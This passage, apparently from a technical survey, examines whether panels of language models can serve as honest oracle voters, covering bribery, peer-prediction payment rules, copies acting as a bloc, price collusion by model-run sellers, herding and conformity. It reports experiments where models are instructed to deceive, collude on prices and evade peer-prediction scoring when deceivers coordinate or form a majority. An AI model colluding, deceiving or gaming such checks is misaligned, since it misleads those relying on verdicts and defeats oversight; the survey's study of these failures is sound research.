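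Secret ballots address bribery more directly. Witnet, the oracle network in which computers vote, aims to prevent voters from proving how they voted until it has distributed the rewards. A voter could then accept a bribe, vote truthfully and claim to have voted for the false answer. But when one block holds a majority of the votes, the verdict reveals how it voted. A briber who knows about the block can offer to pay its operator if the false answer wins, without seeing any ballots.

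### Letting outsiders bet on a voter

The Ethereum Foundation post proposes another way to discourage voters from sharing their votes in advance. After voters have committed to their votes but before they reveal them, anyone can bet that a particular voter will choose answer X with a higher probability than the average voter. Let x be the share of all voters who turn out to have chosen X, and let N be the size of the bet. If the target chose X, the target pays the bettor N(1 − x). Otherwise, the bettor pays the target Nx. A bettor who correctly believes that the target will choose X with probability q therefore earns, on average,

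N[q(1 − x) − (1 − q)x] = N(q − x).

For a bettor without special knowledge of the target, q equals x and the bet earns nothing on average. A conspirator who reveals a vote lets an accomplice bet profitably, and because bets are anonymous, the accomplice can blame a stranger for the bet.

These bets penalise voters for being more predictable than average, so they don't work against a panel of identical copies. If all the copies choose X, then q and x are both 1 and a bettor gains nothing, however easy the votes were to predict. In a mixed panel, the bets can hurt honest voters more than the block. For example, if a block with 60% of the votes chooses the false answer and the other 40% choose the true one, a bettor who can tell the two groups apart earns 0.4N from each member of the block and 0.6N from each honest voter.

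This can happen without anyone leaking a vote, because an outsider can run a publicly available model on the same question. The post describes a similar problem with human voters who take prices from known exchanges. If some always use Bitstamp and others Bitfinex, a bettor who sees both prices can profit from guessing which one a voter uses. Bets also expose voters to a financial risk they did not choose, which someone could use for blackmail. The post suggests limiting the size of a bet according to how much more predictable the bettor claims the target is.

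### Payments that make a shared lie less profitable

Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, tried to find payments that make honesty more profitable than collusion. In their example, a plumber has an 80% chance of being good. Good plumbers satisfy 90% of clients and bad ones 15%. A client earns $1.54 if their review and another client's are both positive, $2.62 if both are negative, and nothing if they differ. Honesty is an equilibrium and earns each client about $1.40 on average, but if all the clients agree to write negative reviews whatever they experienced, they earn $2.62 each.

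Jurca and Faltings compare each review with at least four others and pay more when it matches all but one of them than when it matches all of them. In the plumber example, five honest clients will disagree among themselves 44% of the time. A computer can search for payments that reward honest reviewing more than always writing the same review, while still ensuring that no honest client gains by lying alone.

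The method could work on copies that each make their own observation and all use the same reporting strategy. They might prefer honesty to a constant answer because honest reports would sometimes disagree, and disagreement earns the highest payment. But if all the copies read the same evidence and honestly reach the same conclusion, their reports look like collusion and earn the lower payment. A designer who expects correlated errors could adjust the payments, but as the correlation rises, it would become harder to tell honest reports from a shared lie.

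Jurca and Faltings also considered colluders who can use different strategies or pay each other. They called resistance to collusion "clearly impossible" when one strategic agent controls every identity. Since the payments depend only on the reports, that agent can submit whichever combination pays the most, true or not. An operator who controls all the copies and can give them different instructions has the same power.

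### Matching answers without communication

The calculations for a block assume that copies vote alike. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured how often they do by asking 16 models and 301 people 12 open-ended questions, such as naming a city or a colour. Each model answered each question 50 times under each of three instructions. The table shows how often two independent answers were the same.

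| Instruction | Copies of one model | Different models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 58% | 36% | 14% |
| Match another player | 72% | 52% | 31% |
| Differ from another player | 27% | 8% | 4% |

For two copies to match 72% of the time on average, a model's most common answer must make up at least 72% of its answers on average. That share would usually be enough to control a majority vote. Much of this agreement comes from shared habits, since the copies often agreed even when they had no reason to.

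But the models also changed their answers to match each other. Only 6% chose the number 1 when any positive number would do, compared with 79% when they had to match. In a vote, a similar shift could lead models to report the answer they expect from others instead of their own signal. In this experiment, however, every answer was equally valid, so models could match without saying anything false.

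Telling the models that they faced an identical copy changed agreement only slightly, raising it by 1.7 percentage points when they were trying to match and lowering it by 2 points when they were trying to differ. The information may have added little if they were already reasoning about another language model. Models can act as a bloc even when they don't know they belong to one.

### Reasoning about a copy

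In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that the other players were running the same model. The models then played each game once, without communicating. A score of 0 meant they did as well as in the worst symmetric equilibrium, and 1 meant they reached the best joint outcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of seven types of two-player game.

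The prisoner's dilemma is the most relevant of these games to the P + epsilon attack. In both, one choice pays more whatever the other players do. Players in the dilemma do better if they all reject that choice, and so do voters facing the attack if a false verdict would harm them in some way outside the payment rule. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma and two other games, and most of the smaller open models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the dilemma. These models therefore cooperated more often than players should if they take each other's choices as fixed. This fits superrational reasoning, but the models may also cooperate out of habit. A fair test would require comparing these results with games against a different model.

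Copies did much worse when they had to choose different actions. Several open models scored below −0.5 in such games, where −1 is the worst possible score. Without an operator to assign votes, copies would probably find it hard to split their votes and take an attacker's money. Open models also struggled in teams of two or three players, where almost all their scores were close to zero or negative when there were three possible actions. Success with one copy may therefore not carry over to a large panel.

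Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that models can also overestimate how well they will predict a copy. In their game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light to tell Bob which it is, but they have not agreed what the light means. A correct guess by Bob earns both players 10 points, and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can instead give up 5 points to show Bob the animal, which guarantees a total of 5.

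GPT-5.2 chose this safe option about 75% of the time before the researchers mentioned copies, but only about 5% of the time when they said its partner was an identical instance. Instead, it switched on the light for both animals, which gave Bob no information. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe option much less often than GPT-5.2, so more capable models are not always more cautious. But voting is easier for copies than this game, because they all have the same role and don't have to interpret a signal.

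Shared instructions can make different models agree more often. In the coordination puzzles from Amsterdam and Nottingham, Aharon and colleagues increased agreement between models by telling them to choose the option most culturally relevant to people. With this prompt, the models matched each other at least as well as people did. Extra reasoning did not help. Anyone who writes the prompt for many voters could therefore influence which answer they converge on, even if the voters run on different models.

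### Collusion in markets

Pricing experiments test whether models coordinate when doing so is profitable but bad for others. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, simulated a market in which two sellers each used their own language model to set prices. The researchers told the models to maximise long-term profit and did not mention collusion or let them communicate except through prices. The models quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, and a later version of the experiment with GPT-5.2 gave similar results.

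Small changes in the instructions affected the models' prices, which were higher when the instructions repeated the aim of long-term profit than when they mentioned that lower prices could increase sales. To test whether the models' reasoning also affected their prices, Fish and colleagues replaced some of that reasoning with text from other runs about avoiding a price war. The models then set substantially higher prices.

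In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested whether different models would collude less. Four sellers used inexpensive versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek in 11 combinations, and Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. If each seller maximised its own profit from a single round, all four would charge 1.33, while a monopoly would charge 2.05. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the others charged the monopoly price would raise its profit in that round from 0.20 to 0.34, so each seller had a reason to undercut the others.

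When all four sellers used the same model, Claude captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT captured none because its prices drifted so high that customers left the market. Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Only markets with one seller of each model were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market, and mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models. An oracle designer therefore can't assume that adding a second model will stop collusion.

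Collusion of this kind differs from a joint lie in a staked vote. A high price is not a false statement, and sellers earn more by keeping prices high together, whereas voters under the simple majority rule earn P whether they agree on the truth or on a lie. Lee's sellers also saw the prices from the previous 20 rounds and could respond to a rival who undercut them. Voters on a single question can't respond to a defector before the verdict, but they could respond on later questions if the oracle reused the same voters and published their votes.

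Lee also describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of models chose how much of two products to sell. Enforcement from outside the market reduced collusion, but a prompt prohibiting it did not.

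## Experiments that score language models by peer prediction

Researchers have tested peer prediction on real language models, mostly as a way to grade answers that nobody can check. The scores usually expose a model told to lie, as long as most of the other models are honest. Once half of the models lie, the scores can favour the liars. They also can't expose a mistake that all the models make honestly.

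### Source, target and expert

The main study is by Qiu and colleagues, who scored answers of several hundred words rather than yes-or-no votes. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, then helps to score each pair of participants:

1. One participant is the source and the other is the target.
2. The expert estimates the probability of the target's exact answer without seeing the source's answer.
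3. The expert reads the source's answer and estimates the probability again.
4. The source earns log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

A participant therefore gets a higher reward if its answers help the expert predict what the others wrote. The researchers included three earlier questions with their answers to show the expert how the two participants tend to answer. The full design also rewards the expert for accurate predictions, but the experiments used ordinary models as experts and did not reward them.

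The score is an estimate of mutual information. In the earlier example, two models are each right 80% of the time and agree on 68% of yes-or-no questions. When the source gives the same answer as the target, an ideal expert raises the probability of the target's answer from 50% to 68%, and the source earns log₂(0.68/0.50) = 0.44. When the source gives a different answer, the probability falls to 32% and the source earns log₂(0.32/0.50) = −0.64. The average is 0.10 bits, the same as the mutual-information payment.

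### Two theorems and a pool of copies

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning they assign the same probabilities to every combination of answers. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher score.

The second theorem allows the priors to differ, provided that each is an independent draw from the same population of possible priors. With probability at least 1 − δ, no participant can then gain more than ε by changing alone from honesty to another strategy. This requires the number of participants and the number of experts each to be at least

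[16(I₀ + L₀) / ε] × log[(I₀ + L₀) / ε + |A| / δ].

Here I₀ limits how much one participant's answer can reveal about another's, L₀ limits how far two priors can disagree about the probability of an answer, and |A| is the number of possible answers. With I₀ = L₀ = 1, |A| = 4, ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the formula requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. One term in the proof grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, which would increase the requirement further. Most of the experiments used a handful of participants and one expert. Smaller pools may also work, but the evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

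Adding copies of one model doesn't help meet this requirement. The proof relies on the quirks of individual priors averaging out over a large pool, but copies share the same quirks, so a thousand copies are close to a single draw. Models from different developers may not be independent draws either if they learned from much the same text.

If the expert belongs to the same lineage as the participants, the first theorem may apply instead, because they all share a prior. Honesty is still an equilibrium, but the shared prior can be wrong. The theorem also covers only a participant that changes its strategy alone, whereas copies may change theirs together as a voting bloc. If the expert comes from another lineage, neither theorem covers the pool.

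In slides about the method, Qiu and colleagues recommend a large and diverse pool to make collusion harder, but call this more of a heuristic than a robust solution. They recommend the same remedy for another problem, that a participant has no incentive to report what nobody else knows. A voter with the only correct source in a pool of copies would therefore have no incentive to report it.

### Recovering truthfulness with a tiny expert

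To test the score as a training signal, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which is about one sixtieth the size of the Llama model. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy without using any correct answers.

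For comparison, the researchers repeated the second stage with scores from a judge model that rated the quality of each answer. Peer prediction with the 135M expert worked better than both a judge of the same size and one with 7 billion parameters.

The answers came from four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, only one of which was told to deceive, so honest copies wrote most of the text that the expert had to predict. The result shows that a weak expert can make use of an honest majority, but not what training would do to a pool that mostly lies.

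### Small experts and large participants

Peer prediction scores separated honest participants from deceptive ones better when the expert was much smaller than the participants, whereas a judge usually needs to be about as capable as the models it judges. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size, but judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size.

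Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out much of the answer alone, so a witness adds little. A weak juror depends on the witness, so an honest witness helps more and a dishonest one does more damage.

The pattern has exceptions. In one test, an expert scored two copies of the same model, one honest and one instructed to deceive. SmolLM-360M gave the honest copy of Qwen2.5-3B the higher score on 80% of questions, which fits the explanation. But Qwen2.5-7B did equally well when scoring copies of the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Qwen2.5-3B gave the honest copy of the larger Qwen2.5-7B the higher score on only 44% of questions. The researchers advise choosing an expert by testing several on questions with known answers.

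### One, two or three deceivers

In the collusion test, one, two or three of four copies of Llama-3.1-8B were instructed to deceive. With Mistral-7B as the expert, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest copies, but when there were two or three deceivers, they scored higher.

Some arithmetic shows why the number of deceivers matters. For an ideal expert, the score is symmetric, meaning that one answer helps to predict another exactly as much as the other helps to predict it. Let H be the average score from a pair of honest participants, D from a pair of deceivers and X from a mixed pair. If no participant is paired with itself, the totals are:

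| Deceivers among four | Each honest participant earns | Each deceiver earns | Honesty scores higher if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2H + X | 3X | H > X |
| 2 | H + 2X | D + 2X | H > D |
| 3 | 3X | 2D + X | X > D |

The advantage that two or three deceivers have is what we would expect if their answers predicted each other better than honest answers did. Real experts are not ideal, so they may give two participants different scores. This can help, because an ideal expert would give both the same score even if one of them was lying.

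SmolLM-360M produced better results. Honest copies scored higher than deceivers when there were one or two deceivers, and the results were mixed when there were three. Qiu and colleagues also compared a participant's score for honesty with what it would have scored by deceiving while the others behaved the same. Overall, honesty scored higher with one, two or three deceivers. An honest model would therefore have had no reason to start deceiving, even where the deceivers scored as well as it did.

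That comparison tests whether one participant gains by changing alone. Copies of a model would change together, so the relevant comparison for them is between a pool in which everyone is honest and one in which everyone lies, or H and D in the table. The experiment included neither pool. Each deceiver also had instructions to write a false but convincing answer, but they didn't coordinate on which one. If they had, their answers would probably have predicted each other better, which would have raised D.

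Further tests addressed the concern that the score only rewards similarity to an honest majority. One used equal numbers of honest and deceptive versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma. In another, the deceptive participant was a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without instructions to lie. Smaller experts again separated honest from deceptive participants better than larger ones. The participants came from several model families, so these tests don't show that the method would work as well with models from a single family.

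### Where the score does not follow accuracy

A score that detects deception may still be a poor guide to which answers are correct. Qiu and colleagues found that average scores and average accuracy had a correlation of about 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology and 0.75 in physics. The correlation was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy.

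The researchers also measured the correlation between the score of an individual answer and whether that answer was correct:

| Size of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360M | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With a 7B expert, wrong answers scored higher on average than correct ones. The researchers attribute the low correlations between score and correctness to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome. That doesn't explain the negative correlations, and it explains only part of the weakness in the others, since normally distributed scores that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would still have a correlation of 0.80 with correctness.

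An oracle gives verdicts on individual questions, so the weak correlation for single answers matters more than the stronger correlations across whole subjects. The best result in the table also came from the largest judge. Peer prediction is most useful when no capable judge is available or when the designer expects the participants to deceive the judge.

### Lies and shared mistakes

The deceptive copies in these experiments differ from voters who share a mistake. A copy instructed to lie could have answered honestly under another prompt, and the collusion test always included at least one honest copy for comparison. When every copy sincerely believes the same falsehood, there is no such comparison, and even a perfect detector of dishonesty would find nothing because all the copies are honest.

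A puzzle from the slides by Qiu and colleagues illustrates the problem. The task is to find how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, but the obvious answer is 3, the ratio of the radii. The puzzle appeared on the 1982 SAT, an American college admission test, and its author got the answer wrong.

Suppose that all the copies in a pool honestly answer 3 and one other participant gives the correct answer, 4. An expert might at first put a 60% probability on a copy answering 3, then raise it to 90% after reading another copy's 3, or lower it to 20% after reading the 4. Each copy would earn log₂(0.9/0.6) = 0.58 from every other copy, and the participant who answered 4 would earn log₂(0.2/0.6) = −1.58 from each copy. Training on these scores would teach models to prefer the wrong answer.

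Shared errors raise the reward for honesty, as they do under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. If the errors of the two models in the earlier example had a correlation of 0.8, each would earn 0.66 bits per question instead of 0.10.

### Peer elicitation games

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), one model answers questions and three others, the discriminators, judge whether each answer is correct. The payment compares two discriminators on two separate batches of questions. For each batch, it calculates

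(both say correct × both say incorrect) − (only the first says correct × only the second says correct),

where each term is a number of questions. It then multiplies the results for the two batches. A discriminator that always gives the same verdict earns nothing. The rule is still vulnerable to shared artefacts. In the earlier example, reporting the artefact would earn about six times as much as reporting the truth.

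After ten rounds of updates towards higher payments, the discriminators' majority verdict was 70.7% accurate on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 60.0% for the best alternative method. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it was 87.0% accurate, compared with 78.0%. The individual models also became much more alike in accuracy, which ranged from 42% to 63% on MMLU before the game and from 68% to 69% afterwards.

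Chen and colleagues assume that the discriminators' signals are independent once the truth is known, because the models run separately. But models that run separately can still share errors from training. One of the three discriminators was the same Qwen model that generated the answers, and another was a DeepSeek model built on a Qwen base.

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports that in the cooperative card game Hanabi, copies of one model misread the same teammate far more often than they would if their errors were independent. Most of the excess arose because some teammates were hard for every model to read. A statistical model that accounted only for difficulty and accuracy predicted 3.8 to 11.2 times as many joint errors as independence would. Mixing different models removed the extra joint errors that came from using copies, but not those caused by shared difficulty.

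Chen and colleagues published a small sample of questions, and on two of them all three discriminators initially made the same mistake. The game corrected one mistake, but on the other question the wrong verdict still won two votes to one. The experiments included neither a pool of identical discriminators nor a group trying to collude. The proof that the models converge on honesty assumes that they stay close to a truthful policy throughout.

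In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a related score to train three small models from different families. The models answered in turn, and the last one received all the earlier answers before giving a final answer. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three mathematics benchmarks. Two Llama models of different sizes also improved when trained together, so the method does not seem to require models from different families.

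These gains provide little evidence about whether paying for agreement produces the truth. The training rule makes each model more likely to repeat its own answer, and the effect is strongest when that answer is a poor predictor of the final one. The models were also trying to solve the problems and had no reason to mislead each other.

### Scoring text by shared information

Other methods score written reports, such as reviews or summaries, by how much information they share with another report on the same subject. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to predict one reviewer's text from another's. If the predictions are accurate enough, it is an approximate equilibrium for reviewers to make an effort and report honestly.

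Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, replaced these probabilities with a simpler task, in which a language model classifies whether two responses describe the same source. The score is the share of real pairs it classifies as same-source minus the share of mismatched pairs it classifies that way. When the researchers altered responses to game the evaluation, this method still distinguished faithful from problematic responses with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models used as judges scored 0.54 to 0.67.

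The method's guarantee covers a participant that distorts its own signal, but not participants that share a source of randomness. Robertson and Koyejo also say that the method can fail if participants add "shared but unhelpful overlap". Copies of one model could do this unintentionally by including the same irrelevant details whenever they describe a particular source.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, using seven datasets of reviews, summaries and answers. They tried to raise scores without adding information, for example by rephrasing a text or adding meaningless sentences. These attempts succeeded in 18 to 26 of 30 tests against four models acting as judges, but in none against two versions of the same-source method. With Claude Haiku 4.5, they succeeded in 20 tests when the model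 acted as a judge and in none when it answered the narrower question, so the wording of the task mattered more than the choice of model.

The scores that better resisted manipulation followed human ratings less closely than the judges' scores did. The version that compared whole reports also failed to lower its score in 15 of 37 tests that removed or damaged information, so part of its resistance may come from reacting too little to any change. A version that checked individual statements failed only three of the 37.

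Xu and colleagues assume that a text and its reference are independent given the task, and they altered only one of the two, so their results don't cover two voters who adopt the same trick. One possible defence is to discount agreement that a known feature explains. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) describes a score that can do this for superficial information about a paper under review. In the earlier example, this score would leave the reward for the truth at 0.10 bits, and would reduce the reward for reporting the artefact to zero if the models detected the artefact with independent errors. The designer would have to identify the artefact before using the score this way.

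## Herding, copying and shared evidence

Voters can become more alike during a vote as well as before it. They may see each other's answers, run the same public model or read the same search results.

### How a cascade starts

An information cascade occurs when voters who act in turn have good reason to ignore their own signals. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a simple model in which people see earlier choices but not the reasons for them. Suppose yes and no are equally likely to be true, and each voter's signal is independently right 60% of the time.

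1. Ann follows her signal and votes yes.
2. Bob infers Ann's signal from her vote. If his own signal is also yes, he votes yes. If it is no, the two signals cancel out, and the model assumes that he follows his own. In this case, he votes yes.
3. Carol sees two yes votes and infers two yes signals. Even if her own signal is no, the evidence favours yes by two to one, which makes yes 60% likely. She votes yes whatever her signal is.
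4. Dan learns nothing from Carol's vote, because she would have voted yes anyway. He is in the same position as she was, so he votes yes too, as does everyone after him.

Each voter has reasoned correctly, but a hundred votes may now rest on two signals. Carol believes her answer, but she has not reported her own signal, so her vote adds no new information.

Ann and Bob are both right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time. If they disagree, the next two voters start over. The cascade therefore settles on the wrong answer 0.16 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 31% of the time, however many people vote. If 101 voters all followed their own signals, the majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

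Voters in this model only want to be right. Paying them to agree gives them another reason to follow the crowd. Once one answer has more than half of all the votes, each remaining voter is sure to earn the reward by choosing it, even if they have strong evidence against it.

Commit-reveal voting, the hash-then-reveal procedure that SchellingCoin uses, prevents this by hiding the votes until everyone has committed. Carol then has only her own signal to go on, so she votes no, and the large panel regains its 98% accuracy.

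### Whether language models follow a crowd

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) used four language models to repeat a trading experiment previously run with 32 financial professionals. Participants received private signals about an asset's value and could see earlier trades. The models followed their private signals in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades made up at most 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. But the models joined some profitable cascades when their instructions explained how to maximise profit. A mechanism that pays for agreement could have a similar effect.

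*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found much more herding. For each of 13 models, hundreds of copies took turns choosing four titles from a list of 48 new songs, reading the lyrics and deciding which songs to recommend. Separate groups produced almost the same ranking when copies could not see earlier recommendations, but when they could see how many each song had, early leads grew and the rankings diverged. For all 13 models, when the list was sorted by popularity, the first 30 copies' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to copies that saw no counts did.

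In the original experiment with people, popularity moved back towards a song's underlying appeal in 15 of 16 groups. Among the models, it did not consistently do so, although the more capable ones herded less. The comparison is loose because people listened to the songs and the models only read the lyrics.

The two experiments' results may differ because the traders had a signal of known reliability, while a copy choosing among unfamiliar titles had little reason to prefer one. If so, models will follow a crowd most readily when their own evidence is weak.

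### How often models abandon a correct answer

Conformity experiments support this explanation. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) asked 23 open models questions, then asked again after showing them invented answers attributed to other models. The table shows how often a model that had answered correctly switched to the others' wrong answer.

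| Answers shown to the model | Broad knowledge (MMLU) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Factual recall (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one correct dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four identical wrong answers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

Some of the original answers were lucky guesses, which models change more easily. Of the answers that models kept when one peer was wrong, four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. Wrong peers changed models' answers most often on subjects where the models were least accurate, and model size made no difference.

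If four copies' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the copies are worth about 1.2 independent votes, so they should not be much more persuasive than one. Yet on MMLU, four wrong answers overturned twice as many correct answers as a single wrong answer did.

Other experiments found very different rates. In Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani's *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), 12 open models abandoned 13.3% of their answers when seven peers unanimously gave a wrong one, or 6.7% when the models reasoned before answering. Qu, Fu and Hu's *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) tested four small models with six peers. The models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers when all six peers gave the same wrong answer, compared with 15.6% when the peers were split. In the unanimous case, the rate ranged from 18% for a Gemma model to 96% for a Qwen model.

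Correct peers helped the models less than wrong peers harmed them. In the same test, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers when shown six correct peers, up from 32.7%. Correct peers may have helped less partly because the questions a model first gets wrong are harder. Hussain and Nielbo also found that most instructions meant to protect correct answers made models less willing to accept corrections. Reasoning before answering helped models both keep correct answers and accept corrections, but only on subjects where they could reliably work out the answer.

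How a majority is labelled also affects whether models conform to it. Soffer and colleagues found that models followed a wrong majority 17.4% of the time when told its members were AI systems like themselves, but 6.9% when told they came from another model family. A correct dissenter did not reliably help. If the wrong majority belonged to the model's own group and the dissenter did not, conformity rose to 21.4%.

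The newest models also conform, at least when more than one answer is reasonable. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to choose a word to complete a sentence. The models then saw that ten other participants had all chosen a less favoured word. If the model sometimes chose that word on its own, it now did so in more trials, by 49 percentage points on average, but if the word's meaning was far from that of the model's favourite, there was no increase. Five participants had about as much influence as ten. The sentences had no single correct answer, so the task is closer to an ambiguous market question than to a factual one.

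### Separate votes and debate on 1,189 market questions

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) compared separate voting with debate on questions from Kalshi, a prediction market. The three models were GPT-5 nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B. For each question, they all received the same set of up to ten sources from the search engine Exa.

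| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model (DeepSeek-V3) | 82.42% |
| Majority of three separate votes | 82.93% |
| Separate votes weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after debate | 76.11% |

The weighted vote beat DeepSeek-V3 by only 12 questions, and Kota reports no significance test for the difference. Three models with independent errors would have reached about 91%. The correlations between the panel models' errors were 0.53 to 0.69, so the panel was equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes.

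In the debate, each model answered alone, read the other two models' reasoning and then gave a final answer. Each was told to change its answer only if it found a specific mistake. Kota blames the low accuracy on "persuasive error propagation", in which a confidently wrong model argues a correct one out of its answer. Both models cite the same sources, and neither can prove its interpretation step by step as it could in arithmetic. The debate hurt GPT-5 nano most, the model whose errors were least like the others'. It abandoned 26 correct answers and corrected only 16 wrong ones.

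Peers may persuade through their arguments rather than their confidence. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, peers who claimed to be certain were less persuasive than peers who only stated an answer, while those who gave a short reason were slightly more persuasive on most questions.

However, persuasion explains very little of the fall in accuracy. Only 88 of the 3,567 final answers differed from the model's first answer. Of those, 45 went from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two correct answers. Undoing those changes gives an accuracy of only 75% to 76% before the debate, compared with 81% to 82% for the same models in the separate tests. When all three models agreed at the start, they were right 80.24% of the time, compared with 88.34% for unanimous separate votes.

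Something else therefore caused most of the loss. The two methods used different prompts, and the debate prompt told models to use only the evidence provided, but the study did not test whether this mattered. The results show that debate did not help this panel overall, but they do not show that debate caused the seven-percentage-point loss.

### Predicting a hidden vote

Commit-reveal voting hides other voters' answers, but a voter who can run the same models may be able to predict them. In Kota's test of separate voting, the three models agreed on 978 questions and split two to one on the other 211. Suppose an outsider had given the same evidence to one of the three, picked at random, and it had repeated the answer it gave in the vote. That answer would have matched the majority on about 94% of the questions, compared with only 83% for someone who always knew the truth.

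Under a rule that pays voters for siding with the majority, the outsider would therefore have earned more by copying the model than by knowing every correct answer. The outsider could do this without seeing any votes, so hashing the votes would not prevent it.

A calculation shows when copying becomes the better choice. Suppose a popular model is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and voters who do their own research are right 90% of the time at a cost of c each. All their errors are independent, the panel is large, and everyone who sides with the majority earns P.

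| Share of votes that copy the model | Accuracy of the verdict | A copier earns | An independent voter earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 44% | Nearly 100% | 0.80P | 0.90P − c |
| Above 44% | 80% | P | 0.74P − c |

While copiers are few, independent voters can outvote the model when it is wrong, and their research pays if P is more than ten times its cost. Once copiers hold more than 44% of the votes, the model's answer always wins, and reporting the results of independent research pays less than copying even if the research is free. Raising the reward then makes copying more attractive. If independent voters were right only 60% of the time, copiers would need only 17% of the votes to decide every verdict.

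Human voters face the same payoffs. They can ask a chatbot and submit its answer, and the mechanism cannot distinguish that vote from one based on an afternoon's research. Kota puts the cost of a bot built for UMA's oracle at about half a cent per question, so the saving can be large. Hansen and Lee cite a survey in which the share of American workers using language models rose from 30% to 45% between the end of 2024 and mid-2025. Spiro tested whether model bias had already spread to human forecasters, and the result was inconclusive, but human voters who copy a model's answers will share its errors.

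Some of these voters will honestly believe the chatbot's answer they report, and others may submit it against their own evidence, but neither group adds independent votes. Replacing some of the models on a panel with people therefore helps only if those people have a reason to investigate for themselves.

### Evidence that every voter shares

Even voters who use different models and never try to predict each other can make the same mistakes if they read the same evidence. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) proves that as such a jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, rather than 100%. Suppose the evidence points the wrong way on 10% of questions, and each voter interprets it correctly 80% of the time. One voter is right 74% of the time. A larger panel is right more often, but never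 more than 90% of the time.

Kota's panel made several errors of this kind. One question asked whether Glen Powell would host an episode of Saturday Night Live in its 51st season. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned him, so all three models answered no. Another asked whether the S&P 500 would rise above 6,699.99 in a certain period. It did, but the search had returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and all three models treated the lack of a reported figure as evidence that the index had stayed below that level.

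As with Liu's physics problem, a rule that pays for agreement would have rewarded these honest errors and paid nothing to a voter who had found the announcement about Powell. Giving each voter a different search engine might have prevented these errors, but it would not stop voters from misjudging shared evidence in the same way. On a question about cuts to Medicaid, an American public health insurance programme, the sources contained figures that added up to the required amount. All three models still answered no, because no source explicitly confirmed that the bill had become law.

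Low confidence was a partial warning sign of shared errors. Unanimous verdicts were right 97.87% of the time when the models' average confidence was above the median, and 75.42% when it was not.

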